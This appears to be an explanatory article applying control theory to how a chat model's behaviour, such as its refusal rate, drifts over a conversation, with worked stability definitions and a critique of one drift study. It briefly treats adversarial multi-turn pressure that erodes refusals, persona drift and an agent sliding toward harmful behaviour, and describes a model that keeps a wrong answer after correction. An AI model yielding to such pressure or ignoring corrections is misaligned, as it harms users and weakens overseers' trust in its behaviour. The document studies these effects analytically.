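# Mathematical models of how stable a language model's behaviour is over a conversation

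## A conversation as a system with state and input

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation, and its behaviour can change during that conversation. A model that refuses a request at the first message may grant it at the tenth. A model told to write formally may slip into a casual tone half an hour later, even though the program has not changed. The mathematics for describing such shifts comes largely from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with whether a system such as an aircraft or a furnace returns to its setting after a disturbance. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, review how the two fields have drawn on each other, including work that treats a language model as a dynamic system with its own state. All of this work aims to describe how the probabilities that a chat model assigns to its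 possible replies change from turn to turn, and when they stay close to their starting values.

### How a reply becomes input

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into predictions. During a conversation the weights stay fixed and only the text changes. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a marker that ends the reply. In *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of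 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, this probability approaches 1. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding.

Multiplying the token probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for each possible reply, given the text so far. That text is the transcript: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. One user message and the reply to it make up a turn, which is the unit of time in most of the models. If hₜ is the transcript before turn t, uₜ the user's message and yₜ the reply, a conversation follows two rules:

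- yₜ is a random draw from the output distribution P(y | hₜ, uₜ)
- hₜ₊₁ is hₜ followed by uₜ and yₜ

The second rule creates feedback, because whatever the model writes becomes part of what it reads next. Suppose a model would refuse a certain request nine times in ten, and two people make that request in the same words. The model refuses one person and complies with the other. Its weights and settings are the same in both conversations, but the transcripts now differ, so its output distributions may also differ from the next turn on. A causal effect of a model's earlier behaviour on its later behaviour in the same conversation is called carryover.

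In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) describe the same loop token by token and note that it is unusual for control theory. The state grows at every step, while a physical system's state has a fixed size. The user and the model also take turns adding tokens to the state, whereas an aircraft's engine thrust and momentum act at the same time.

### The transcript as exact state

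The state of a dynamical system is what one needs to know now to predict its future, given the inputs still to come. For a chat model, the transcript is an exact state. Soatto and colleagues describe the model itself as a stateless map whose only memory is the window of recent text.

Commercial services work this way. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, a developer by default sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI's *conversation state*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes each request as "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, but the old text still goes back through the model, and OpenAI bills for it each time. Anthropic also lets developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so a researcher can replace one past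 reply, leave everything else unchanged, and attribute any systematic difference in the next reply to carryover.

The model may receive a different transcript from the one the user sees, so a researcher who has saved all the visible text may still not have the whole state. Every model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens it can handle at once, including the new reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for current Claude models. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an optional feature that replaces earlier messages with a generated summary when a conversation nears a set threshold. An instruction from turn 2 then influences turn 200 only as far as the summary preserves it. Many models also write out reasoning before they reply. Depending on the model, Anthropic keeps this reasoning in the transcript for later turns or removes it, while OpenAI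 returns it in encrypted form.

A smaller complication comes from hardware. The same transcript can produce different replies even with greedy decoding, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *The Token Not Taken*, a 2026 paper on randomness in AI agents, repeats the lab's explanation that a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the rounding errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on the small model Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight identical copies, the reply diverged from the solo run at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same reply as the solo run. This test shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. Since a changed token becomes part of the input for everything after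 it, a single greedy run is not a noise-free measurement of how a conversation unfolds.

With that reservation, a model writing on its own has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states, with roughly V to the power K states. The paper lists all 14 states of a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, along with every transition between them. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the table of transitions would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

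They also prove that if such a chain is left running, its prompt eventually stops affecting its output, which settles into one long-run distribution. This result has almost no bearing on a conversation, partly because the theorem is about a model with no user. The speed of convergence also depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from any full window of text to any other within K steps. With their illustrative value of one in a million for ε and a million-token window, their bound on the distance from the long-run distribution takes around 350 billion tokens to fall by half.

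### Three ways to summarise a transcript

Nobody can estimate 10⁹⁶³² probabilities, so every usable model replaces the transcript with something small. In *GenCtrl*, an Apple toolkit for testing how far users can control a generative model, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) call the replacement step a readout map, a function that takes a reply and returns a measured value, such as its length or a formality score. A behavioural measure is a number computed in this way from the replies or from the model's internals, and behavioural drift is a change in that measure over the turns of one conversation. In most of the mathematics, the measure, or something close to it, then serves as the state, the quantity that the equations carry from one turn to the next.

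The crudest summary is a label for each turn that records whether some behaviour is present. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses such labels and counts how often each one follows itself or the other. In a ten-turn conversation, for example, a model might refuse at turns 1, 2, 3 and 6 and comply at the others. Compliance follows two of the four refusals, and four of the five compliances that have a successor. The estimated probability of complying is therefore 0.5 after a refusal and 0.8 after a compliance, though ten turns are far too few to trust these figures. Labels take little compute and are easy to read, but they don't distinguish a refusal that had a probability of 51% from one that had a probability of 99%.

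A distance keeps more of this information. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which compares a distribution q with a reference distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all outcomes y, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the reference refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, while the model under test refuses with probability 0.6 and complies with probability 0.4. The divergence is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.23, so the order matters. The choice of reference matters more, since against a reference that refuses 99% of the time, the same model scores 1.18, nearly four times as much, with no change in its own behaviour.

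Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compute this quantity at every turn. Here q is the token-by-token distribution of the model under test, and p is that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, given the same history and the user's original goal. This measures how far apart the two models are at the same turn. It does not directly measure how far the tested model has moved from its own starting point, because both models could drift together and stay the same distance apart. To measure that movement, p would have to be the tested model's own distribution at the first turn, on the same question.

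Labels and divergences come from a model's outputs, while a projection comes from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they turn text into scores. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions as themselves and as hundreds of characters, such as a jester, a ghost and a consultant. They subtracted the characters' average activations from the default assistant's to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's projection is the dot product of this axis with the activations averaged over the reply's tokens.

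Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation is (2, 1). The projection is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If a later reply has the activation (1, 0.5), the projection drops to 1, and the model has moved away from its default. However, an activation of (0, 2.5) also projects to 2, even though it is a very different internal condition from (2, 1). Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and much of their variation is off the axis. On ordinary chat replies, the main directions along which the characters differ account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

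All three summaries give the same value to many different transcripts, so the Markov property, which holds automatically for the transcript, becomes an assumption that needs testing. The advantage of a summary is an equation short enough to solve. The modeller writes a rule that takes the value at one turn to the value at the next, and looks for a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged. If the rule is "halve the value and add 2", the fixed point is 4, and a start at 10 leads to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, moving towards 4. The rule "double the value and subtract 4" has the same fixed point, but a start at 4.1 leads to 4.2, then 4.4, moving away from 4. Dongre and colleagues use an averaged version of this idea, in which the equilibrium is the divergence at which the expected change over the next turn is zero.

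### Four kinds of input

What the user contributes at each turn is the input, and the mathematics treats it as a force that acts on the state. Whether a system counts as stable depends heavily on which inputs one has in mind (and on the definition of stable, of which there are several). An invented example makes the dependence visible. Let xₜ be the deviation of some behavioural measure from its starting value, and let half of it survive each turn:

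xₜ₊₁ = 0.5 xₜ + uₜ

If messages unrelated to the behaviour push it up or down by 1 at random, the pushes largely cancel and x stays around zero, with a typical deviation of about 1.2. If the user instead repeats one message that always pushes up by 1, x starts from zero, goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2. The system is stable in the sense that it settles, but not in the sense that it returns to where it began.

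An adversarial user chooses each message after seeing the replies, to move the model away from its intended behaviour. In the example, such a user can move the model no further than 2 if no message pushes by more than 1. The bound depends on that limit. Suppose that one message in a thousand pushes by 50. Users who pick messages at random will send one about once in a thousand turns, so a study of a few hundred ordinary turns will probably miss it. An adversary who has found such a message will send it on the next turn instead of leaving it to chance.

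Another language model is a different kind of input because its messages depend on the replies it receives. If it returns 0.6 of any deviation, so that uₜ = 0.6 xₜ, the rule becomes xₜ₊₁ = 1.1 xₜ, and a deviation of 1 grows to 6.7 in twenty turns. Without this input, the same system would have lost almost all of the deviation.

Experiments support the general point, though real models are much less tidy. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default on the Assistant Axis during coding and writing help. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI, even though the simulated users were not attempting an attack. So even friendly messages can push a model steadily in one direction, and a test made up only of coding questions would have overstated how stable these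 models are.

Wang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), found that a model told to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on, ended up alternating between two versions. Each version is a fixed point of two rounds taken together, but not of a single round. Later work cited in the same paper used an instruction to negate the text instead, and found that the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether the sequence settled into a narrow range of texts or kept producing new ones.

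In Ko and Geiping's experiments, two models debated for 20 turns. Copies of the same model ended in a region characteristic of that model. A model paired with a different one tended to end closer to its partner's region, but the influence was unequal. Claude Haiku moved its partners more than they moved it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. How far a model strays in such a setting therefore depends on both models and can't be determined from measurements of one alone.

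## Formal definitions of stability

Control theory and probability theory contain several definitions of stability, and the same conversation can meet one and break another. One small equation, a general form of the invented rule used above, is enough to show where they differ:

xₜ₊₁ = λ xₜ + k uₜ + wₜ

Here xₜ is the deviation of a behavioural measure from a reference value at turn t, and uₜ is the user's input. The coefficient k sets how strongly the input affects the deviation, and wₜ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent from turn to turn. The memory coefficient λ is the fraction of a deviation that carries over from one turn to the next.

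Suppose a model initially refuses a certain borderline request with probability 0.9, and let x be the drop in that probability. Let u = 1 for a message that presses for compliance and u = 0 for a neutral message. In the worked example, λ = 0.6 and k = 0.1. The equation doesn't keep the probability between 0 and 1, so it can only describe moderate deviations.

### The steady level and the spread around it

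If the user presses at every turn and there is no noise, x goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.16, 0.196 and 0.218. It is approaching the rule's fixed point, here called the steady level x*:

x* = λ x* + k u, so x* (1 − λ) = k u and x* = k u / (1 − λ)

With these numbers, x* = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the refusal probability settles at 0.65. Subtracting x* from both sides of the rule gives xₜ₊₁ − x* = λ (xₜ − x*), so the distance to the steady level shrinks to 60% of its size each turn. When the user stops pressing, the steady level moves back to 0 and x falls from 0.25 to 0.15, then 0.09, then 0.054.

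Noise spreads the values around the steady level. If the variance of x has stopped changing and equals v, then one more turn must leave it at v. Multiplying x by λ multiplies its variance by λ², and the new noise adds σ², so

v = λ² v + σ², which gives v = σ² / (1 − λ²)

For σ = 0.04 the variance is 0.0016/0.64 = 0.0025, so the standard deviation is 0.05. If the noise is normal, the refusal probability under constant pressure would then lie between 0.55 and 0.75 on about 95% of turns. More memory increases the spread, so at λ = 0.95 the same noise produces a standard deviation of 0.13.

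At λ = 1, deviations no longer fade, and both formulas divide by zero. Each push lowers the refusal probability by another 0.1 without levelling off, so nine pushes would bring it to zero. Noise accumulates even without pushes. The variance after t turns is tσ², so the standard deviation reaches 0.2 after 25 turns and 0.4 after 100. When λ is above 1, deviations grow each turn even without further pushes or noise.

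A short conversation may not show which case applies. With a weaker push of k = 0.01, ten turns of pressure produce a deviation of 0.08 at λ = 0.95 and 0.10 at λ = 1. If the noise is 0.04 per turn, this difference of 0.02 is too small to see in one conversation. If the pressure continued, however, the deviation would level off at 0.2 with λ = 0.95 and keep growing with λ = 1.

### Lyapunov and asymptotic stability

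The oldest definition, from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is about small disturbances to a system at rest. An equilibrium at x = 0 is Lyapunov stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that |xₜ| < ε at all later turns whenever |x₀| < δ. It is asymptotically stable if xₜ also goes to 0.

The toy model shows the difference between Lyapunov stability and asymptotic stability. In this example there is no input or noise, and an odd first reply sets x to 0.02. At λ = 0.6 the deviation fades, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. At λ = 1 the deviation stays at 0.02, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. At λ = 1.1 the deviation doubles about every seven turns, so the equilibrium is neither.

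In a conversation, the disturbance could be a typing error or one casual phrase in an otherwise formal reply, followed by messages unrelated to tone. The model's behaviour is Lyapunov stable if the effect of a small enough disturbance stays small, and asymptotically stable if that effect also fades over time. It meets neither condition if even a very slight casual phrase at turn 1 regularly leads to a wholly casual style by turn 20.

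Mathematicians can prove such a property without solving the equation by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. For the toy model, V(x) = x² works because each step multiplies V by λ² = 0.36. With noise, the expected next value is 0.36V + 0.0016, so V falls on average only when it is above 0.0025. This threshold corresponds to a deviation of 0.05, the same spread as before.

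### Boundedness

A system is bounded if |xₜ| never exceeds some number M. Many behavioural measures meet this condition trivially. A refusal probability, for example, stays between 0 and 1 however the model behaves, so knowing that it is bounded is uninformative. Boundedness is informative when the measure has no upper limit, as with a KL divergence, or when the researcher fixes M in advance at a value well inside the possible range. A conversation then violates the bound if |xₜ| exceeds M even once.

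Requiring that a system's state never exceed a limit is very demanding when the system is subject to random noise. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) show why in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, for systems with normally distributed noise. For any limit, each step has some fixed probability p of a shock large enough to carry the state past it. The probability of staying within the limit for K steps is then at most (1 − p)ᴷ, which goes to zero as K grows. The paper therefore uses boundedness in probability, which requires the state to stay within a bound M for a stated number of steps K with probability at least 1 − ε.

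When a language model samples text at any positive temperature, every possible reply has a probability above zero, including the worst one. For a measure computed from the replies themselves, an absolute guarantee of stability would therefore require something besides the sampling, such as an output filter. Without one, a researcher can show at most that the probability of failure is small over a stated number of turns.

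### Contraction

Stability can also be defined by comparing two conversations with each other, rather than comparing one with a resting point. Suppose the two have different histories and then continue with the same messages. The system is contracting if the gap between them shrinks at least geometrically, so that after t turns it is at most C ρᵗ times the original gap, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016) write in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* that all solutions "forget" their initial conditions.

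Suppose one user of the toy model has already lowered the refusal probability by 0.3, another has not, and both send identical messages from then on. The messages add the same amount to both deviations, so they don't affect the gap between them, which shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18 after one turn, 0.108 after two and 0.023 after five. This calculation gives both conversations the same random draws, so the noise cancels too. Real conversations have separate draws, so their output distributions should converge, but individual replies can still differ.

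An experiment can test for contraction. A researcher takes two different transcripts, appends the same ten user messages to each, and lets the model reply. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how often the model refuses one test request at the end of each conversation. If the two refusal rates are still as far apart as they were before the ten messages, contraction fails for that measure.

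Contraction should not hold for some measures. A user who mentions a peanut allergy at turn 1 expects the recipe at turn 30 to differ from the one another user would get. A model that contracted in every respect would forget names, instructions and facts. A developer might want contraction in tone or in willingness to refuse, along with lasting memory of what the user has said.

Two conversations can also become more alike while both move away from where they began. If the user presses harder each turn, so that uₜ = t, the gap between the conversations in the toy model still shrinks to 60% of its previous size each turn, but both deviations grow without limit. Tran and colleagues distinguish contraction from convergent dynamics, in which every solution approaches a single bounded path, and give examples showing that neither property implies the other.

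### Input-to-state stability

Users rarely fall silent after one disturbance, so a definition for conversations has to allow for continuing input. Input-to-state stability is the standard one. In the form that Culbertson and colleagues use, with the disturbance in the role of the input, it requires that

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(largest |u|)

where β shrinks to zero as t grows, and γ is zero for zero input and increases with the size of the input. The β term covers whatever deviation was there at the start, and the γ term covers what the user adds.

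Applying the toy rule over and over, without noise, gives xₜ = λᵗ x₀ plus k times the past inputs, each discounted by λ for every turn that has passed since. The discounts add up to at most 1/(1 − λ). With the numbers above,

|xₜ| ≤ 0.6ᵗ |x₀| + 0.25 × (largest |u|)

So a user who presses at strength 1 can't move the refusal probability by more than 0.25 from a fresh start, and one who presses half as hard can't move it by more than 0.125. The definition allows constant pressure to displace the model for as long as it lasts, but the displacement must fade once the pressure stops. The effect must also shrink toward zero as the input does. A model violates the definition if its refusals still haven't recovered long after the user has dropped the subject, as can happen in systems with tipping points. The toy model violates it at λ = 1, where any steady push, however weak, eventually takes x past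 any limit.

The same condition can apply to pairs of conversations. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a version that compares two starting states under two different input sequences. In the toy model, the gap between two conversations is at most 0.6ᵗ times the initial gap plus 0.25 times the largest difference between their inputs. For a chat model, this would mean that two users who make the same request in slightly different words see at most slightly different behaviour once the effect of their histories has faded.

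A bound of this kind depends on knowing how large an input is and how much it can affect behaviour. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model supervises a physical controller, such as a robot's or a power grid's. If the controller is already input-to-state stable and the model's errors are bounded, the combined system should stay near its target, at a distance that grows with the errors. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and note that language models lack the boundedness and continuity that such analyses normally require. The stability in their template comes from the controller, so it is no evidence that the language model's own behaviour would be stable in a long conversation.

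### Convergence to a stationary distribution

Even a settled conversation varies from turn to turn. A distribution over states is stationary if a system that has this distribution at one turn also has it at the next. Under constant pressure and with normal noise, the toy model approaches a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.05, whatever its starting point. At λ = 1 it has no stationary distribution, because the variance keeps growing. Conversations would lack this kind of stability if the refusal rate kept trending downwards, or if different openings led to different long-run rates.

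The convergence theorem of Zekri and colleagues, for a model that writes on its own, rests on four conditions:

- the vocabulary is finite
- the model reads only the last K tokens, and the oldest token drops out as each new one arrives
- the weights are fixed and the temperature is positive, so every token always has some chance of coming next
- nobody adds text from outside

Text shorter than the window can only grow, so the chain never returns to those states. Every token is possible at every step, so the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps by overwriting all of it. A window made of one token repeated K times can be followed by itself, which rules out a fixed cycle. A finite Markov chain with these properties has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting state.

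The third condition excludes greedy decoding and the common practice of sampling only from the few most likely tokens, because both methods give some tokens a probability of zero. Low temperatures satisfy the condition but can make convergence extremely slow. In the 14-state toy model of Zekri and colleagues, the chain took about 30 steps to converge at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, and it had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

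A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 to the power 100,000, or 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, possible full windows. The theorem bounds the distance from the stationary distribution after n tokens by (1 − 2ε) to the power n/K − 1, with n/K rounded down, where ε is again the smallest probability of a move between two full windows. The probabilities of all the destinations from one window add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 10⁻⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The one in a million that Zekri and colleagues use as an illustration is therefore far too large for a model of this size. Even with the largest possible ε, the bound takes about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁴ tokens to fall by half. The chain might converge sooner than the bound requires, but the theorem is no reason to expect convergence within a conversation.

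Most conversations don't reach the part of the chain that the theorem describes. A hundred turns of 500 tokens fill only half of such a window, so the chain visits each state along the way just once. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that because a growing context never returns to an earlier state, the usual results on stationary distributions do not apply directly.

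The theorem also leaves out the user. If the user followed a fixed random rule that depended only on the text in the window, the model and user together would again form a Markov chain, and one could ask whether it settles. But people change their aims and remember things that have dropped out of the window. In practice, calling a conversation stationary means that the distribution of some behavioural measure has stopped changing under a specified kind of user, and supporting that claim requires data.

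### Staying inside a safe set

None of these properties limits how bad a single reply may be, which is often what matters for safety. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) starts from a set of safe states that the user of the theory chooses. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Noise can make this impossible, so the paper calculates the probability that the system leaves at least once within K steps. In one example, the safe set is |x| < 1 and each step adds a normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation 1. Even with the best possible controller, the system has a more than 30% chance of leaving the set at each step, so it has only about a 2% chance of staying inside for ten steps.

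A conversation is stable if, with at least a stated probability, the model's behaviour stays acceptable at each of the next K turns. A single unacceptable reply counts as leaving the acceptable set. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) define the worst case over a class of adversarial users this way in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They calculate that a guarantee of 0.95 per turn falls to about 0.60 over ten turns if the per-turn guarantees are simply multiplied.

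Let the safe set in the toy model be x < 0.4, so that the refusal probability stays above 0.5. Under constant pressure, the steady level of 0.25 is three standard deviations below the limit. The chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 0.13% at any one turn, and at most 2.7% at least once over 20 turns. If the user presses 1.6 times as hard, the steady level rises to 0.4, and in the long run the model is outside the safe set on half of all turns. The value of λ is still 0.6, and the system is as stable as before by all the earlier definitions.

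With λ = 1 and no pressure, the toy model wanders with no tendency to return, but it has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching 0.4 within 20 turns. A test that only counts failures over 20 turns would give these two systems nearly the same score, although only one of them has a steady level to return to. Their failure rates would differ more in longer conversations.

### Measure, reference and class of inputs

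A claim that a model is stable is incomplete under any of these definitions unless it includes what to measure, what to compare it with, and which messages the user may send.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion about stability because equal steps on one scale are unequal on another. A fall in refusal probability from 0.99 to 0.98 is the same size as a fall from 0.50 to 0.49, but in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of refusing) the first fall is about 18 times as large. A push with a constant effect on one scale has a varying effect on the other, so the same data can give a constant λ and k on one scale but not on the other.

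Text has no natural scale of measurement. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model transforms text, and that researchers turn the text into points in space only afterwards, to measure it. Classical theorems assume that the rule is differentiable or has a known limit on how far the output can move for a given change in the input. Nobody can verify these conditions for a transformation driven by prompts, so the terms of stability theory are easier to apply to conversations than its proofs.

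Whether behaviour counts as stable depends just as much on the reference it is compared with. Under constant pressure, the toy model has an asymptotically stable equilibrium at x = 0.25, and x = 0 is not an equilibrium. A comparison with the first reply shows a drop of 25 percentage points, while a comparison with behaviour at turn 10 shows almost no change. For contraction the reference is the other conversation, for stationarity it is the long-run distribution, and for safety it is the boundary of the safe set.

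A bound can fail for inputs outside the assumed class, as in the earlier example of a rare, strong message. Liu and colleagues' formal guarantee covers only messages within a few character edits of a reference message. It does not cover attacks that rewrite the request or build up to it over several turns.

### Stable and desirable behaviour

All these definitions describe how behaviour changes, regardless of its quality. A repetition loop, for example, is a stable state that resists disturbance, even though its output is useless. A model that has begun to repeat a sentence may go on repeating it, because each copy raises the probability of the next. In experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, Farid found that the gap in score between the repeated token and the highest-scoring alternative grew as the loop continued, then levelled off. Escape then depended on random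 sampling, and larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop.

The same mathematics can also describe an agent settling into harmful behaviour. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses the squared distance from a hypothetical "contaminated" equilibrium of an AI agent as its Lyapunov function. A decrease in this function would mean that the agent was moving closer to contamination. The paper presents this as an interpretation, not a theorem, because the true state space and transition probabilities of a deployed system are not accessible.

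A chat model can also be stably wrong. Suppose it states that 17 × 24 = 398, and the user replies that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which sum to 408. If the model repeats 398 no matter what anyone writes, then k = 0 and its deviation from its first answer is always zero. It therefore meets every definition above, provided the safe set contains its first answer, even though it should have corrected that answer.

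Bare insistence from the user should have little effect on a model's replies, while a sound argument should have a large and lasting one. The toy equation can't represent this difference with a single λ. At λ = 0.6, the effect of pressure fades quickly, as it should, but so does the effect of a correction. Five turns after a correction changes the model's answer to 408, only 8% of the change remains. A better description would need separate values of k for insistence and evidence, and a second state variable with λ near 1 to retain the effect of evidence. Estimating these parameters requires experiments with both kinds of message. On a test that contains only unsupported pressure, a model that changes its answer only when given good reasons gets the same top score as one that never changes it.

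## Drift that returns to a steady level

In October 2025, Dongre and colleagues fitted a close variant of the toy equation to real model outputs. They concluded that drift levels off at a finite value, and that simple reminders lower this value. In their data, divergence stayed within a band for about ten turns. But the evidence that something pulls it back is much weaker, because their test gives the same result when successive turns are unrelated. Studies of longer conversations have also found lasting decline.

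### The recurrence

Let Dₜ be the tested model's KL divergence from GPT-4.1 at turn t. The proposed rule is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change in the divergence, which depends on the current divergence. The noise ηₜ stays between −ε and ε, and δₜ ≥ 0 is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the user's goal. The steady level D* is the divergence at which the expected change is zero.

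Dongre and colleagues write that conversations converge to D* if g is monotone and the noise is bounded. This condition is too weak, because g(D) = 0.1(D − 10) is monotone but pushes divergence away from 10. For convergence, g must be positive below D* and negative above it, and must not be so steep that each correction overshoots D* by more than the original error.

The simplest suitable choice is a straight line, g(D) = a + bD, with b between −1 and 0. Writing λ for 1 + b turns the rule into the toy equation, with the divergence as its state:

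Dₜ₊₁ = a + λDₜ + ηₜ − δₜ

Without reminders, the steady level is D* = −a/b. If a = 4 and b = −0.4, then λ = 0.6 and D* = 10.

A reminder at every turn lowers the steady level by δ/(1 − λ), so reminders with δ = 2 would lower it from 10 to 5. A single reminder initially lowers the divergence by 2, but the reduction shrinks to 1.2 a turn later and 0.4 after three turns. In this model, two reminders in a conversation therefore cause two temporary dips, and a lasting reduction requires continued reminders.

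### A bound that can turn negative

Without reminders, each turn multiplies the distance from D* by λ and adds at most ε. The toy model's bound therefore carries over, with the noise in place of the user's input:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + ε/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.6 and ε = 1, the divergence ends up within 2.5 of its steady level.

Dongre and colleagues give this bound with (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ) as the last term, where δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. Their version fails when δ̄ is larger than ε, because the first term fades to zero and the upper bound on an absolute value eventually becomes negative. With δ̄ = 2 in the example, the bound approaches −2.5. This case matters most to their argument because they give δ̄ > ε as the condition under which reminders lower the steady level.

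The error is treating a one-sided bound as a two-sided one. Reminders only lower D, so they tighten its upper limit and loosen its lower one. If the reminders have constant strength, measuring distance from the new steady level, D* − δ/(1 − λ), repairs the bound, with ε/(1 − λ) as the last term. In the example, the divergence then ends up within 2.5 of 5. The repaired bound also does not require δ̄ > ε, because regular reminders lower the steady level however weak they are compared with the noise.

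### The two experiments

In the first experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. From turn 2, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, first for a slightly more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, then for bigger departures. Each conversation lasted eight turns, and some included reminders of the rules at turns 3 and 6. Dongre and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. In one example with a tighter limit of 130 words, the smaller Llama wrote 118 words at turn 1, then 170 and 160, and returned to 125 after a reminder at turn 4.

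The divergence fluctuated without rising steadily, even as the requests grew more extreme. Its running average settled near 15.0 for the 70B Llama and 17.5 for the 8B. Taken literally, a KL divergence of 15 means that the tested model gave its typical choices about three million times the probability that GPT-4.1 gave them. A gap that large is hard to believe for two competent models summarising photosynthesis, and it may result from how the calculation handles tokens to which GPT-4.1 assigns almost no probability.

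The inconsistent values for GPT-4.1's divergence from itself are another reason to be cautious about the scale. This divergence should be exactly zero when both copies read the same text, but the paper gives it as below 0.05 in one place, near 0.7 in another and 1.8 in the fitted equation.

The second experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer deals with the service agent of a shop or an airline. The tested model played the customer, who had a goal and a list of constraints. In one conversation the customer was supposed to keep their date of birth private and gave it anyway. Reminders restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 model acted as judge and scored each message from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation. The averages over all turns were:

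| Model | KL, no reminders | KL, reminders | Judge score, no reminders | Judge score, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

With reminders, the divergence was 6% to 12% lower and the judge scores were 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. The judge's input included GPT-4.1's message alongside the one being scored, so the score may partly reflect resemblance to GPT-4.1. A separate measure of similarity in meaning fell slightly for two of the three models. Another table in the paper lists divergences between 0.21 and 0.53 and judge scores of 4.1 or more for much the same comparison, which is inconsistent with the averages above.

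### Regression to the mean

Dongre and colleagues looked for a pull towards a steady level by regressing the change in divergence, ΔDₜ = Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ, on the current divergence Dₜ. They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force, because high values then tend to be followed by a fall. The table gives their fits, with the implied λ = 1 + b added. R² is the share of the variation in ΔD that the line accounts for.

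| Model | Condition | Slope b | Implied λ | Estimated D* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.957 | 0.043 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | −0.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.049 | −0.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.007 | −0.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.432 | −0.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.444 | −1.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

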